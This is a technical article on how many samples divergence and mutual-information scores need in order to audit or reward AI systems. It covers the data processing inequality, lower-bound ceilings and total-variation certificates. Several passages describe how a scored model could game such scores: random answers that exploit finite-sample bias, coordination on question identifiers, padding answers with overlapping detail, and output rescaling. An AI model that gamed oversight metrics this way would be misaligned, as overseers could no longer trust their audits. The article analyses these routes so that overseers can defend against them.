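# How many samples do divergence and mutual information scores need to oversee AI systems?

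## Divergences, mutual information and what an overseer samples

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Mutual information uses a divergence to measure how much knowing one random quantity tells us about another. Both are old tools of statistics and information theory, and researchers have recently proposed using them to oversee AI systems: to reward a language model for informative answers, to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or to check that a deployed model still behaves as it did when its developer tested it. In all of these uses, nobody knows the distributions. The overseer has only a limited number of samples, and that number determines what the score can guarantee.

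An overseer typically cannot check answers but can collect many of them. For example, a laboratory may ask a model to review scientific papers that its own staff lack the expertise to judge. It can easily ask for a thousand more reviews, or put the same papers to other models. It could also ask another language model to grade the reviews, but Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that such judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the answering model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask whether two answers share information about the same source instead of which answer is better. This requires no answer key, only many reports, which the overseer can collect.

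### Reward and audit

An overseer can use such a score as a reward, training the model to raise it. The overseer can also use it as an audit statistic to help make a decision, such as whether to release a model or call in a human investigator.

Qiu and colleagues give a small "expert" model one participant's answer and measure how much this raises the log-probability the expert assigns to another participant's answer. They average these gains to compare models, and use the same gains for training by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question.

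The two uses tolerate different errors, though. Training averages over a great many rewards, so random noise in any one of them largely averages out, but the model can learn to exploit a systematic error. An audit happens only once or a few times, and the overseer cares about the chance of a wrong verdict, so the full effect of noise matters. A score can also move from one use to the other. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that metrics built to measure text increasingly serve as optimisation targets. A developer who discards every model version that fails an audit is also optimising against the audit, though slowly.

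### The divergences on one table

Take two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, and for each outcome x form the ratio t = P(x)/Q(x). Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0; convex means that f of an average never exceeds the average of f. The f-divergence is the average of f(t) under Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all x.

An f-divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. Ali and Silvey, and separately Csiszár, introduced this family in the 1960s as a generalisation of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (Sason and Verdú, 2015, *f-Divergence Inequalities*). Three members of the family matter here.

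| Divergence | f(t) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | ½·\|t − 1\| | 0 to 1 |
| KL | t · ln t | 0 to infinity |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0 to infinity |

Total variation can also be defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. Some authors, including Sason and Verdú, leave out the factor ½, which doubles every value.

Let P be the joint distribution of two reports, and let Q be the distribution they would have if they were independent and each kept its own frequencies. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) defines the divergence between P and Q as f-mutual information. KL gives Shannon mutual information, and the other two divergences give TV information and chi-squared information. An overseer can sample from P by taking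 two reports on the same source (a matched pair) and from Q by taking two reports on different sources (a shuffled pair).

Suppose two models each answer yes or no to whether a paper's main claim holds, with these joint probabilities:

| | Model B: yes | Model B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model A: no | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each model answers yes half the time, so under independence every cell would be 0.25. The ratio t is 1.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it.

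- TV information: ½ · (4 × 0.15) = 0.30.
- Shannon information: 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.
- Chi-squared information: 0.5 · 0.6² + 0.5 · 0.6² = 0.36.

Matched pairs agree 80% of the time and shuffled pairs 50% of the time, and the TV information is the difference, 0.30. If a pair is equally likely to be matched or shuffled, the best strategy is to guess "matched" when the answers agree and "shuffled" when they differ, which is right 65% of the time. The Shannon information is the average gain in the log-probability of B's answer from seeing A's, the kind of gain that Qiu and colleagues measure. For a two-by-two table, the chi-squared information is the squared correlation between the answers (here 0.6²).

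Pinsker's inequality shows that KL is at least 2·TV², and another bound that Sason and Verdú list shows that it is at most ln(1 + chi-squared). In the table, KL is 0.193, which lies between these bounds of 0.18 and 0.307. An overseer who has established a TV information of 0.30 has therefore also established at least 0.18 nats of Shannon information. But a small TV does not limit KL, since two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence.

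The difference in range also grows with the number of possible reports. If two models always give the same report, drawn uniformly from k possibilities, their TV information is 1 − 1/k and their Shannon information is ln k. When k rises from a thousand to a million, TV information rises only from 0.999 to 0.999999, while Shannon information doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

### The data processing inequality

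A garbling is any change to a report, random or not, that uses only the report itself. The data processing inequality is the theorem that no garbling can raise a report's mutual information with another report, whichever f-divergence is used to measure it.

A garbling moves probability between the rows of the table by the same rule in the joint distribution and in the independent one, so each new ratio t is a weighted average of old ratios from the same column. Since f is convex, f of that average is at most the same weighted average of the old values of f. Summing over the cells proves the result.

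If model A flips its answer at random with probability 0.1, the diagonal ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.48, and the off-diagonal ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.52. Both move towards 1, the value under independence. The mutual information changes as follows for other flip probabilities.

| Chance that A flips its answer | TV information | Shannon information (nats) | Chi-squared information |
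|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.193 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.046 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.193 | 0.36 |

Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, give the general rate at which noise reduces divergences. Flipping a binary report with probability δ leaves at most a fraction |1 − 2δ| of the total variation (TV) and at most (1 − 2δ)² of the KL or chi-squared divergence. A little noise therefore reduces KL proportionately more than TV. With a flip probability of 0.1, TV information drops by a fifth and Shannon information by more than a third.

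Kong and Schoenebeck turned this theorem into a payment scheme for peer prediction, the problem of getting honest answers from people when no one can verify them, as in a survey about involvement in crime. They pay each person the mutual information between that person's reports and a peer's. Any way of misreporting an observation garbles it, so misreporting cannot raise the payment, whatever the peer does. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy. The same argument applies when a language model replaces the person and a training reward replaces the payment, and it is the main reason to expect these scores to resist gaming. A model cannot raise its reward by hiding what it found, padding its answer with stock phrases or answering at random.

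No such scheme can remove the exception in the bottom row of the table. A model that always says the opposite of what it believes still conveys all its information, since anyone could undo the relabelling. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful scheme can score honesty strictly higher than consistent relabelling unless it uses prior knowledge of how the answers are distributed.

The inequality also applies to audits. An overseer who sorts the outputs of an old and a new model into "refused" and "complied" applies the same processing step to both, so the divergence between the sorted outputs cannot exceed the divergence between the models. A true difference in refusal rates therefore proves that the model has changed, but a model can also change in ways that leave its refusal rate the same.

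### Where the protection stops

The theorem is about the true mutual information, which an overseer can only estimate. Kong and Schoenebeck call their general scheme "wishful thinking" because computing the payments requires the full joint distribution. Their concrete version tallies the answers and pays the mutual information calculated from that tally, but the proof assumes infinitely many questions.

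With few questions, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the overseer tallies only two pairs of answers, and the peer says yes or no with equal chance. A model that always says yes gets an estimated TV information of 0. If it flips a coin instead, there is a one in four chance that each model gives different answers to the two questions. The answers then look perfectly dependent, and the estimate is 0.5. Coin-flipping therefore averages 0.125, although the true information is still zero. More pairs shrink this advantage, but no finite number removes it, because the estimate is sometimes positive and never negative.

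The theorem also covers only alterations that use no new information. As Xu and colleagues state it, the transformation must have "no additional access" to the reference report. Suppose every question carries an identification number that both models can see, and both say yes when it is odd. Their answers now always agree, so TV information rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and Shannon information from 0.193 to 0.693 nats, even though both models have stopped assessing the papers. Kong and Schoenebeck exclude this by assuming that the questions are alike in advance and that each person gets them in a separate random order, so nobody can tell them apart without doing the work. Language models reading real documents can easily tell the questions apart. Robertson and Koyejo identify a milder form of this problem, in which a model packs its answer with source-specific detail that is useless to a reader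 but overlaps with what other models write. They did not test a model that optimises for such overlap.

A high mutual information score also doesn't mean that the models are correct, because two models with the same misconception agree with each other and score well. More samples won't help, since this problem remains even when the overseer knows the score exactly.

### What the overseer may want guaranteed

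"Estimating the information" can stand for several different aims, and their costs in samples are far apart.

An overseer may want a lower bound, such as "with 95% confidence, these reports share at least 0.2 of TV information". Robertson and Koyejo base their payments on bounds of this kind. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so the overseer needs to know how high a bound the samples can support. That depends heavily on the divergence. For Shannon information, a lower bound that must hold for every possible distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the sample size.

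To show that a model has *not* changed much, the overseer needs an upper bound on the divergence between the old and new models, and rare behaviour makes that hard to get. If one in a thousand of the new model's responses is of a kind the old model never gives, and the two otherwise match, the total variation between them is 0.001 but the KL divergence of the new model from the old is infinite. A test of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no such response. A larger test can miss an even rarer response in the same way, so samples alone can never put a finite upper bound on KL. The overseer has to add an assumption about what the models can do, or read their output probabilities directly.

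For a reward, it can be enough that the estimate is right on average. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. Any single value may be far off, even negative, but the mean over repeated sampling equals the true quantity. The data processing inequality then holds for the average reward, so coin-flipping no longer earns extra on average. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, treat this property as the crucial link between the theorem and any real payment. Shannon information has no unbiased estimator from a fixed number of samples because, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains, only polynomials in the joint probabilities have one, and a logarithm is not a polynomial. Other measures do have one. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*,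 constructed a measure from the determinant of the table that needs only twice as many tasks as there are possible answers.

A developer choosing between two versions of a model may only need to rank them correctly. Qiu and colleagues present their scores as relative in this sense, and not comparable across different evaluators. An estimator that misses half of the information for every model preserves the ranking, but one that misses a larger share for some models than for others can reverse it. For example, if the true values are 0.30 and 0.24, and the estimator captures 70% of the first and 90% of the second, the scores are 0.210 and 0.216, which puts the models in the wrong order.

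Even without such distortion, ranking models can take more samples than showing that one model's score is above zero. Suppose the overseer scores a model by how much more often its matched pairs agree than its shuffled pairs. About 20 pairs of each kind are enough to put a true score of 0.30 two standard errors above zero. Separating that model from one with a true score of 0.24 by two standard errors takes about 950 pairs of each kind for each model.

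### What counts as one sample

All of these counts assume independent samples from one fixed distribution, and a large set of model outputs may contain far fewer of those than it seems to. What counts as one sample depends on the quantity being estimated. For the drift between two models on a single prompt, a sample is one response. For their behaviour across a whole field of use, a sample is a freshly drawn prompt and a response to it. For mutual information, a sample is a pair of reports on a freshly drawn source. Aznag and colleagues define their samples this way and also require each agent to keep one strategy across all tasks.

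Suppose an overseer wants to estimate a model's refusal rate over some class of requests, and the rate averages 50% across prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Sampling one response to each of 1,000 different prompts gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Sampling 100 responses to each of ten prompts, for the same total, gives a standard error of 9.6 points, about what 27 independent samples would give. More responses to those ten prompts would hardly reduce the error.

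An overseer can make the same mistake on a larger scale with pairs. Two reports on each of 100 sources can form 100 matched pairs and 9,900 shuffled ones, but every report appears in 99 of the shuffled pairs, so one odd report affects all 99. Robertson and Koyejo ran 870 comparisons on the responses to each source document. To compute confidence intervals for their item-level detection scores, they resampled whole documents, which accounts for the dependence by keeping all comparisons on one document together.

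Reuse is most harmful when the same items both select the scoring rule and supply the final score. Suppose an overseer has 20 candidate critics, which are rules or prompted models that guess whether a pair is matched or shuffled, and all 20 guess at random. The overseer tests each on 50 matched and 50 shuffled pairs, and scores it by adding the share of matched pairs it recognises to the share of shuffled pairs it recognises and subtracting one. Every critic's true score is zero, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 0.19. A confidence bound that treats this critic as the only one tested would be wrong. Robertson and Koyejo require the decision rule to be fixed before anyone sees the sample. An overseer who has already used the data to choose among critics can get the same protection by drawing new sources for the final score.

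## How many samples a KL or Shannon information guarantee needs

From N samples, a guaranteed lower bound on KL divergence cannot reliably exceed ln N, and one on Shannon information cannot reliably exceed 2 ln N + 5. These limits hold even if an overseer fixes the scoring rule in advance and draws fresh, independent samples. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved them for every possible method of computing such a bound in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*.

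### The ceiling for KL divergence

Suppose an overseer wants to show that a distribution P is far from a distribution Q. The overseer knows the exact probability of every outcome under P and has N independent samples from Q. The overseer uses both to compute L, with a method that guarantees, for any P and Q, that the KL divergence of P from Q is at least L with probability 1 − δ. McAllester and Stratos prove that if N is at least 2, L is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. This holds even if the true divergence is thousands of nats.

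The proof mixes a little of P into Q, too little for the overseer to notice.

1. Define a new distribution Q′ that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N.
2. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under Q′ as under P. The ratio P/Q′ therefore never exceeds N, and the KL divergence of P from Q′, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, is at most ln N.
3. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, all N samples from Q′ come from its Q part. This probability is 1/4 for N = 2 and rises towards 0.37 as N grows. When it happens, the sample is just like one from Q itself.
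4. The guarantee must also hold for Q′, so on samples from Q′, L exceeds ln N with probability at most δ. If L exceeds ln N with probability r on samples from Q, it does so with probability at least r/4 on samples from Q′. So r is at most 4δ.

For example, suppose P always answers in Latin, and 10,000 responses from Q contain no Latin. The KL divergence of P from Q is infinite if Q never uses Latin, but only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, if Q answers exactly as P does one time in 10,000. In the second case, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such answer, so the overseer cannot safely report a divergence of more than 9.2 nats.

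*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same ceiling for an overseer who knows less about P and has only N samples from each distribution.

### Ranking two models by KL divergence

A developer may only want to know which of two new models, A or B, has stayed closer to an approved model P. This depends on the KL divergence of P from B minus that of P from A. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument of McAllester and Stratos to confidence intervals for such differences.

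Suppose the developer knows P exactly and has N samples from each new model. Mixing 1/N of P into A would bring P's divergence from A down to at most ln N, and the developer cannot rule out such a mixture from the samples. The same is true for B. A valid interval for B's divergence minus A's has to cover both possibilities, so with probability at least 1 − 8δ its width is at least the sum of the two divergences minus 2 ln N. If the true divergences are 30 nats for A and 40 for B, and N is 10,000, the interval must run at least from −20.8 to 30.8. It contains zero, so the developer cannot tell which model is closer to P, although the true difference is 10 nats.

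Amalanshu and colleagues state this minimum width for a different case, in which the developer knows A and B exactly and has samples only from P. It cannot hold there in general, because if A and B are identical, the developer knows without any samples that the difference is zero. Another of their theorems covers that case and gives a much smaller minimum width, equal to the sum of the KL divergences of A from B and of B from A, divided by N.

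### The ceiling for mutual information

Shannon information is the KL divergence between matched and shuffled pairs, but the ln N ceiling does not carry over directly. That theorem applies when P and Q are unrelated, whereas an overseer can recombine N matched pairs into N(N − 1) shuffled ones, so the ceiling for Shannon information is higher. McAllester and Stratos prove that with N ≥ 50 matched pairs, any lower bound that is valid with probability 0.99 for every distribution is at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 0.96.

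The factor of 2 in 2 ln N comes from the birthday problem. Suppose someone draws 100 million pairs of reports from the true distribution and stores them in a file, and the overseer gets 10,000 random picks from this file. The mutual information in such picks is at most the logarithm of the number of entries, ln(100 million) = 18.4 nats. There are about 50 million ways to compare two of the picks, and each comparison has a one in 100 million chance of finding the same entry twice. There is therefore about a 61% chance that no entry comes up twice, in which case the sample is just like one from the true distribution. So the overseer cannot safely report more than 18.4 nats, which is 2 ln N for N = 10,000.

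McAllester and Stratos use the same effect in a proof about entropy, the average of −ln p(x), which measures how unpredictable a report is. Two reports cannot share more information than either one contains, so any lower bound on their mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy of each. They consider bounds that use only the sample counts (how many outcomes came up once, twice and so on), because the names of the outcomes do not affect entropy.

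The proof sorts the outcomes from most to least likely, keeps the probabilities of the first kN², and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN². The altered distribution has 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). It differs from the original only among the rare outcomes, each of which has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). N samples from either distribution repeat a rare outcome with probability about 1/(2k). When none repeats, the sample counts cannot distinguish the two distributions. A valid lower bound must therefore stay below ln(2kN²) for the original too, except with probability δ + 1.01/k. With δ = 0.01 and k = 34, that probability is 4% and the limit is 2 ln N + 4.2, just below the theorem's 2 ln N + 5.

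In a favourable case, an overseer can get fairly close to this ceiling. Suppose two models give identical reports on each of 10,000 sources, and no two sources get the same report. The overseer can then be confident that reports on different sources match less than about once in two million comparisons, which certifies roughly 14 nats. This is more than ln N, which is about 9.2, so Ozair and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they conclude that certifying I nats of mutual information takes e^I samples. The second theorem requires only about e^((I − 5)/2) samples.

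### How the ceilings compare with the information in long texts

| Samples | KL ceiling (nats) | Mutual information ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 14.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 23.4 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 32.6 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 46.4 |

These ceilings matter when the true value is large, but not to an overseer who only wants to show that two reports share at least 0.2 nats. Certifying 100 nats of mutual information takes at least 4 × 10^20 pairs, which would take over 13 million years to collect at a million pairs a second. If one model's reports share 40 nats with a reference and another's share 80, a bound from 10,000 pairs cannot reliably go above 23.4 nats for either.

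Texts of ordinary length seem to share this much information. McAllester and Stratos used language models to estimate the information between pairs of related news articles, which averaged nearly 300 words, and got 120 bits, or 83 nats. For English sentences of about 20 words and their German translations, they got 55 bits, or 38 nats. Certifying the 83 nats for news articles would take at least 10^17 pairs. Their training set had 68,348 pairs, enough to certify at most 27 nats.

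The two halves of a text share more information when the text is longer. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, split passages from books and Wikipedia in half and estimated the mutual information between the halves from the probabilities that large language models gave them. The estimate grew as a power of the passage's length over thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, put the exponents in that work at about 0.57 to 0.76 and also found power-law growth in long documents using other models.

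The number of samples needed for a guarantee then grows very quickly with passage length. If two adjacent passages share 50 nats of mutual information and the exponent is 0.6, passages ten times as long share about 200 nats, and the minimum number of samples rises from 6 billion to about 10^42.

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. Lufkin and colleagues point out that the result of their own method need not equal the true information or even bound it. But the true values would have to be far lower than the estimates for an overseer to certify them with a realistic number of samples.

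### The error in MINE's guarantee

An earlier theorem seemed to promise much better. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced an estimator called MINE, which trains a neural network T to give each pair of reports a number. Training maximises

(average of T over matched pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

If both averages are exact, this quantity is a lower bound on the Shannon information for any T. The theorem concerns a network whose output always lies between −M and M, and it gives a number of samples that is supposed to bring the estimate within ε of the best value such a network can reach. For a given network size and ε, that number grows only about as fast as M³.

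Such a network can give an estimate of at most 2M nats, so M has to grow in proportion to the information. The theorem therefore implied that the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the information, but McAllester and Stratos had proved that a guarantee needs exponentially many.

McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to a step in the MINE proof that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean. For a quantity whose values span a range of width R, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as R². The output T spans a range of width 2M, but the second average is of e^T, which can be anything from e^(−M) to e^M. Belghazi and colleagues applied the inequality to e^T as if it had the range of T. With the correct range, the number of samples needed has a factor of about e^(2M) instead of M². The paper's 2021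 revision still contains the error.

The difference is small when M is small but grows rapidly with M. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) used the faulty formula to calculate that a network with 10,000 parameters and M = 1 needs 18,756,256 samples for an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence. For M = 10, which allows values up to 20 nats, the same formula gives about 5.5 billion. Replacing M² with e^(2M) raises this to 2.7 × 10^16. Even this is too low, because taking the logarithm of the second average can magnify its error by another factor of e^M.

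Later researchers proved error bounds for neural estimators with a limited number of samples. But *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) reports that these bounds apply to shallow networks with bounded parameters and involve a tradeoff between two errors, since a small network may be unable to represent the true dependence and a large one needs more samples.

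### Reports with few possible values

The proof for mutual information relies on there being many outcomes that the overseer has not seen. If the overseer knows in advance that a report can take only k values, the number of unseen outcomes is limited, and they can estimate entropy accurately from enough samples.

The obvious method is to count how often each value occurs and calculate the entropy from those frequencies. On average, this underestimates the entropy by about (k − 1)/(2N) nats, so the overseer needs many more than k samples. Valiant and Valiant showed that a better method needs only on the order of k/ln k. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, then worked out how accurate the best possible estimator can be. Its mean squared error for the least favourable distribution is, up to constant factors,

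(k/(N ln k))² + (ln k)²/N.

To get within ε nats, an overseer needs on the order of k/(ε ln k) or (ln k)²/ε² samples, whichever is larger. The first requirement comes from systematic error and the second from random variation. With simple counting, the squared systematic error over N samples is on the order of (k/N)², so the first requirement rises to k/ε.

Wu and Yang reach the best rate by approximating the entropy formula with polynomials, which have unbiased estimators. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, independently used the same idea and also applied it to mutual information. Mutual information is the sum of the two reports' entropies minus the entropy of the pair. If each report can take k values, the pair has k² possible outcomes, and the number of samples needed depends mostly on these. The table shows the approximate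 number of samples needed for an error of 0.1 nats, leaving out constant factors.

| Values per report | Possible pairs | Samples needed | Most information the reports can share (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 720,000 | 6.9 |
| 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 billion | 10.8 |

Fifty thousand tokens is a typical vocabulary size for a language model, so the last row covers reports that are one token long. The number of possible paragraphs is astronomically large.

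An overseer can sort long reports into a few categories. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the categories is a lower bound on the mutual information between the full reports. But with ten categories, this bound can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, however much information the reports share.

Simple counting also gives unrelated reports a positive score on average, as in the coin-flipping example. With 100 values per report and 100,000 samples, the average score is about 0.05 nats.

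Testing whether two reports share any information may take fewer samples than measuring how much they share. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) proved that telling zero information from at least ε takes at least about k/ε samples when both reports have k possible values, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 values and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 samples, compared with 720,000 for an estimate. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) uses this result to derive a minimum for testing whether two distributions have the same entropy. An auditor could use such a test to check whether a model's answers have become more or less varied.

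### Other ways around the ceilings

The theorems apply only to guarantees that hold for every distribution, so an overseer who assumes something about the distribution can do better. Suppose two quantities follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with correlation ρ. Their mutual information is then −½ ln(1 − ρ²), and 10,000 samples determine it to within about 0.01 nats (one standard error), however large it is. No comparable formula is known for text. In the Gaussian case, the remaining obstacle is rounding. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, calculate that the information is only 6.56 nats when ρ is a millionth below 1, which is about the limit of single-precision arithmetic.

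Guarantees that rest on weaker assumptions can hide how many samples an estimator needs. Foresti and colleagues analysed an estimator based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. If the distribution is smooth enough, the number of samples it needs grows only linearly with the number of dimensions and less than linearly with the mutual information. But the distributions of strongly dependent variables are not smooth in this sense. For two Gaussian variables, the constant that measures the lack of smoothness grows roughly as e^(2I), where I is their mutual information.

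The same estimator recovered about 100 of 128 nats for correlated Gaussian variables, but only 50 for uniform variables with the same dependence. Rescaling each uniform variable into a Gaussian one would therefore double the estimate without adding information. An overseer who relies on a smoothness assumption has to consider whether a model could benefit from such rescaling.

The KL ceiling also disappears if the overseer can read the probabilities of Q and has samples from P. The overseer guesses a distribution G for P before seeing the samples, then averages ln(G/Q) over them. The true average never exceeds the KL divergence of P from Q. If ln(G/Q) stays within a range of 100 nats, 10,000 samples determine that average to within 1.5 nats with 99% confidence. With a good guess, the overseer can therefore certify a divergence far above 9.2 nats. This is useful for measuring a model's drift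 from an earlier version whose probabilities the developer can compute, but less useful for mutual information, which depends on how likely a report is across all possible sources. A model gives the probability of a report given one particular source, so the overseer would still have to sample sources to estimate the average.

An overseer can also give up the guarantee and use an estimate, as McAllester and Stratos did for news articles. They argue that the lack of a guarantee is unsurprising, because a high lower bound on the entropy of text implies that no predictor, however intelligent, could predict the text well. They liken proving such a bound to proving that superintelligence does not exist.

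The last option is to use a different divergence. Robertson and Koyejo extended the birthday argument to other f-divergences. The ceiling becomes the largest value that the divergence can take on 2kN² outcomes. For total variation, this ceiling is almost exactly 1, the maximum value of total variation.

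## What total variation makes cheaper and what it gives up

Mixing a 1/N share of P into Q caps the KL divergence of P from the mixture at ln N, and the change can easily go undetected in N samples. Total variation changes far less, because the mixture moves Q's probability for any event only 1/N of the way towards P's. The total variation between P and the mixture is therefore exactly (1 − 1/N) times its old value. With 10,000 samples, such a mixture lowers a total variation of 1 only to 0.9999.

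The same holds for contamination by any other distribution. Michel and Näf (2020) note in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* that replacing a share δ of Q with draws from a distribution C gives a mixture whose total variation from Q is δ times that between C and Q, and so at most δ. By the triangle inequality, the mixture's total variation from any third distribution differs from Q's by at most δ.

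McAllester and Stratos's proof for KL also works for total variation, but the limit it gives is harmless. No method can reliably certify a total variation above 1 − 1/N from N samples of Q.

### One ceiling on three scales

Robertson and Koyejo state the corresponding limit for mutual information as their Theorem 3.3, which covers every f-divergence with a finite f(0). Suppose an overseer has N pairs of reports and a method whose lower bound is valid with probability 1 − δ for every distribution. Choose any whole number k and let M = 2kN². With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the lower bound is at most

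f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M) · f(0).

This is the mutual information of two reports that always agree on one of M equally likely answers. For N = 1,000 and k = 20, M is 40 million, and the ceilings are as follows.

| Divergence | Formula | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| KL | ln M | 17.5 nats |
| Total variation | 1 − 1/M | 0.999999975 |
| Chi-squared | M − 1 | 39,999,999 |

Robertson and Koyejo distinguish bounded divergences such as total variation, whose ceilings improve polynomially with N, from unbounded ones such as KL, whose ceilings grow only logarithmically. Chi-squared does not fit this division, because it is unbounded but its ceiling grows as N². All three rows describe the same pair of reports on different scales, so the height of a ceiling is a poor guide to how easily an overseer can certify a useful amount. The total variation row shows only that the theorem rules out no realistic target,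 such as 0.2 or even 0.99.

An overseer can also fall far short of the ceiling. The theorem concerns methods that use only a table of how often each pair of reports occurred, not the reports' content. Suppose the overseer has 1,000 pairs of long reviews, and no review occurs twice. The table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with a single 1 in each. Two models that always agree produce this table, but so do two models whose reviews are unrelated. A valid method must return zero for the unrelated models, so it must also return zero for the agreeing ones.

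A critic that reads the reviews can do better because it can recognise when two of them discuss the same paper. The theorem as stated does not cover such a critic, but the earlier argument about a file of stored pairs does. With 40 million stored pairs, 1,000 random picks have only about a 1% chance of including a repeat, and the information in the file cannot exceed the ceilings in the table, so the ceilings hold for every method.

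This argument also avoids a gap in the published proof, which assumes that two samples give the same table whenever no rare pair repeats. The tables can still differ, because they also record when two different pairs share one report.

### How many pairs a fixed critic needs

An overseer can use a fixed critic to certify a lower bound on the TV information. The critic labels matched pairs "matched" at its true positive rate, and shuffled pairs "matched" at one minus its true negative rate. The critic advantage is the difference between these two rates. Total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, so the critic advantage never exceeds the TV information. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, point out that any event chosen in advance gives a lower bound in this way,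 without assumptions about the distributions.

The number of pairs follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With N matched and N shuffled pairs, the estimated advantage is a sum of 2N independent terms (plus a constant), and each term can change it by at most 1/N. The probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is then at most 2·exp(−Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

N = ln(2/δ)/ε² pairs of each kind.

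| Accuracy at 95% confidence | Matched pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 369 | 369 |
| ±0.05 | 1,476 | 1,476 |
| ±0.02 | 9,223 | 9,223 |
| ±0.01 | 36,889 | 36,889 |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the reports or the number of possible reports, so 1,476 pairs of each kind are enough for both one-word answers and 300-word news articles. By contrast, certifying the 83 nats of mutual information that such articles seem to share would take at least 10^17 pairs.

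Suppose a critic recognises 80% of 1,476 matched pairs and 85% of 1,476 shuffled pairs. Its estimated advantage is 0.65, so the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the TV information is at least 0.60. By Pinsker's inequality, the Shannon information is then at least 0.72 nats. This lower bound can never exceed 2 nats, because total variation is at most 1.

The pairs have to be independent. A matched pair uses one source and a shuffled pair uses two, so an overseer who never reuses a source needs 4,428 sources for an accuracy of ±0.05.

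An overseer who plans to choose among several critics needs only moderately more samples than for one critic. To have all m critics' estimates within ε at once, the overseer replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2m/δ). For 20 critics and an accuracy of ±0.05, this raises the number of pairs from 1,476 to 2,674 of each kind. The overseer can then test all 20 on the same pairs and keep the best, without new sources.

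A critic that outputs a probability also needs a cutoff, and the obvious choice of 0.5 can miss a real difference. In a simulation, Michel and Näf drew data from a 12-dimensional Gaussian distribution P, and from a distribution Q in which 1% of the data came from a shifted Gaussian. They trained a classifier to tell P from Q and tested it on 10,000 new samples of each. With a cutoff of 0.5, it did no better than chance. With a cutoff of 0.7, it attributed 75 of the Q samples and only 13 of the P samples to Q. This gives an advantage of 0.0062, when the true total variation is at most 0.01.

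Michel and Näf also provide a bound that remains valid for large samples when the overseer tries every cutoff on the same test data. In the simulation, it certified a total variation of 0.0022, while their bound for the fixed cutoff of 0.5 certified nothing. The overseer still has to train the classifier on separate data.

More pairs make the estimate of a critic's advantage more accurate but do not improve the critic. A critic that calls every pair matched, for example, has an advantage of zero no matter how much information the reports share.

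### Ranking systems with scores near 1

Total variation takes few samples to certify partly because its scale is compressed at the top. Suppose one pair of models always agrees on one of 1,000 equally likely answers, and another pair always agrees on one of a million. The second pair shares twice as many nats as the first, but the two pairs' TV information differs by less than 0.001.

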